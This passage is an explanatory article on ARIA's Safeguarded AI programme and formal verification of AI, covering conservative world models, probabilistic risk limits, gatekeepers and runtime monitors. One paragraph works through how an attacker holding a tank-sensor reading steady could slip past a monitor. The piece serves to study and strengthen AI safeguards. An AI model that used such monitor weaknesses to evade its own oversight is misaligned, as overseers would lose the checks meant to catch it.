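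Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is conservative, meaning that it includes every behaviour the real system might show, even if it also includes many that the system never will. *Funded projects*, a page from ARIA, the British research agency that finances much of this work, lists this kind of sound over-approximation as an aim of the agency's theory projects. The approach works well if engineers know the system's limits, such as the most water a pump can deliver. However, the verifier also rejects some good plans, such as filling the tank for three steps, which would have been safe with an accurate sensor and no rain.

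In other settings, a conservative model restricts an AI system much more. If the system is choosing a message to send to a person, the model has to allow for almost any reaction, including a violent one, so the verifier would reject every message. A less cautious model would let messages through, but it would need a reliable theory of how people react.

Uncertain starting conditions are manageable over short periods, because a reachability calculation can start from every state that fits the measurements and the system can measure again before its next action. Longer plans are harder because measurement errors can grow. An error of one millimetre that doubled every second would exceed a kilometre after 20 seconds.

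Stating the guarantee as a probability can make it less strict. In *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This would allow an AI to act even if no action is completely safe. But small risks add up over many actions. If each action carries a risk of up to one in a million and the system takes a thousand actions a day, the expected number of failures could reach 0.37 a year.

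Such a limit also depends on correct probabilities, and an opponent can make a rare event happen on purpose. Ammann's programme therefore calls for models that can also represent *Knightian uncertainty*, where no one can reliably assign a probability to an event. To handle this, a verifier can require the limit to hold for every probability in a range, or for every action an opponent might take. This again requires deciding what the opponent can do.

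The missing specifications are less of a problem in narrow domains. Engineers can state a power grid's safe voltage range, even though they can't define harm in general. People still have to write and check those specifications, and Ammann's programme funds research into how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

Supporters would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simple backup controller if observations don't fit the world model. This can catch accidental modelling errors, but it is less reliable against an attacker, and a conservative world model can make it weaker still. Suppose the pump is draining the tank by 1 unit per step and an attacker holds the sensor reading at 5. The world model allows for rain adding 1 unit per step, so a constant reading looks normal. If there is no rain, the tank runs dry without setting off the monitor. A separate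 rain gauge would expose this attack, unless the attacker could falsify its readings too.

### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt described here to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials with mathematical safety guarantees. The AI would act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its proposals.

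ARIA changed this plan in late 2025, cancelling an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper and putting the money into general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since become director, adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

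The agency also moved its applications work to cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's overview page, explains that the original aim was to offer a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service. That aim assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, but by the time of the change it had. None of these reasons shows that gatekeepers don't work, but the change moves the programme towards problems with clearer specifications.

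Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. There is some evidence that this kind of verification works. Ammann cites an earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

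In 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and £2 million to £3 million for a separate testing team that would attack their work. Applications closed on 1 July, and ARIA says it will announce the winners in the coming months. It has since opened a rolling call for more software teams, which will work in eight-week cycles. Each team has to state what its proofs assume about attackers, and the testing team will then try to break the software. This should give better evidence than proofs alone, because the testers can also look for faults in the assumptions and the unverified code.

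ARIA also continues to fund theory projects, including one at Oxford on formal certification of AI agents and one at Birmingham on certificates for systems that involve chance. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, one of the researchers who proposed safeNLP, co-leads a project on a logic for verified machine learning. Several other theory projects have closed, including one on verifying neural networks. ARIA plans to release the resulting tools as open source.

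The applied projects have so far produced mainly groundwork. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* reports a method for coordinating large numbers of small devices on a power grid, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help keep the grid's frequency stable. This work is useful, but neither project has produced a verified AI system that works in an open environment. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve, but the programme runs only until the end of 2027.
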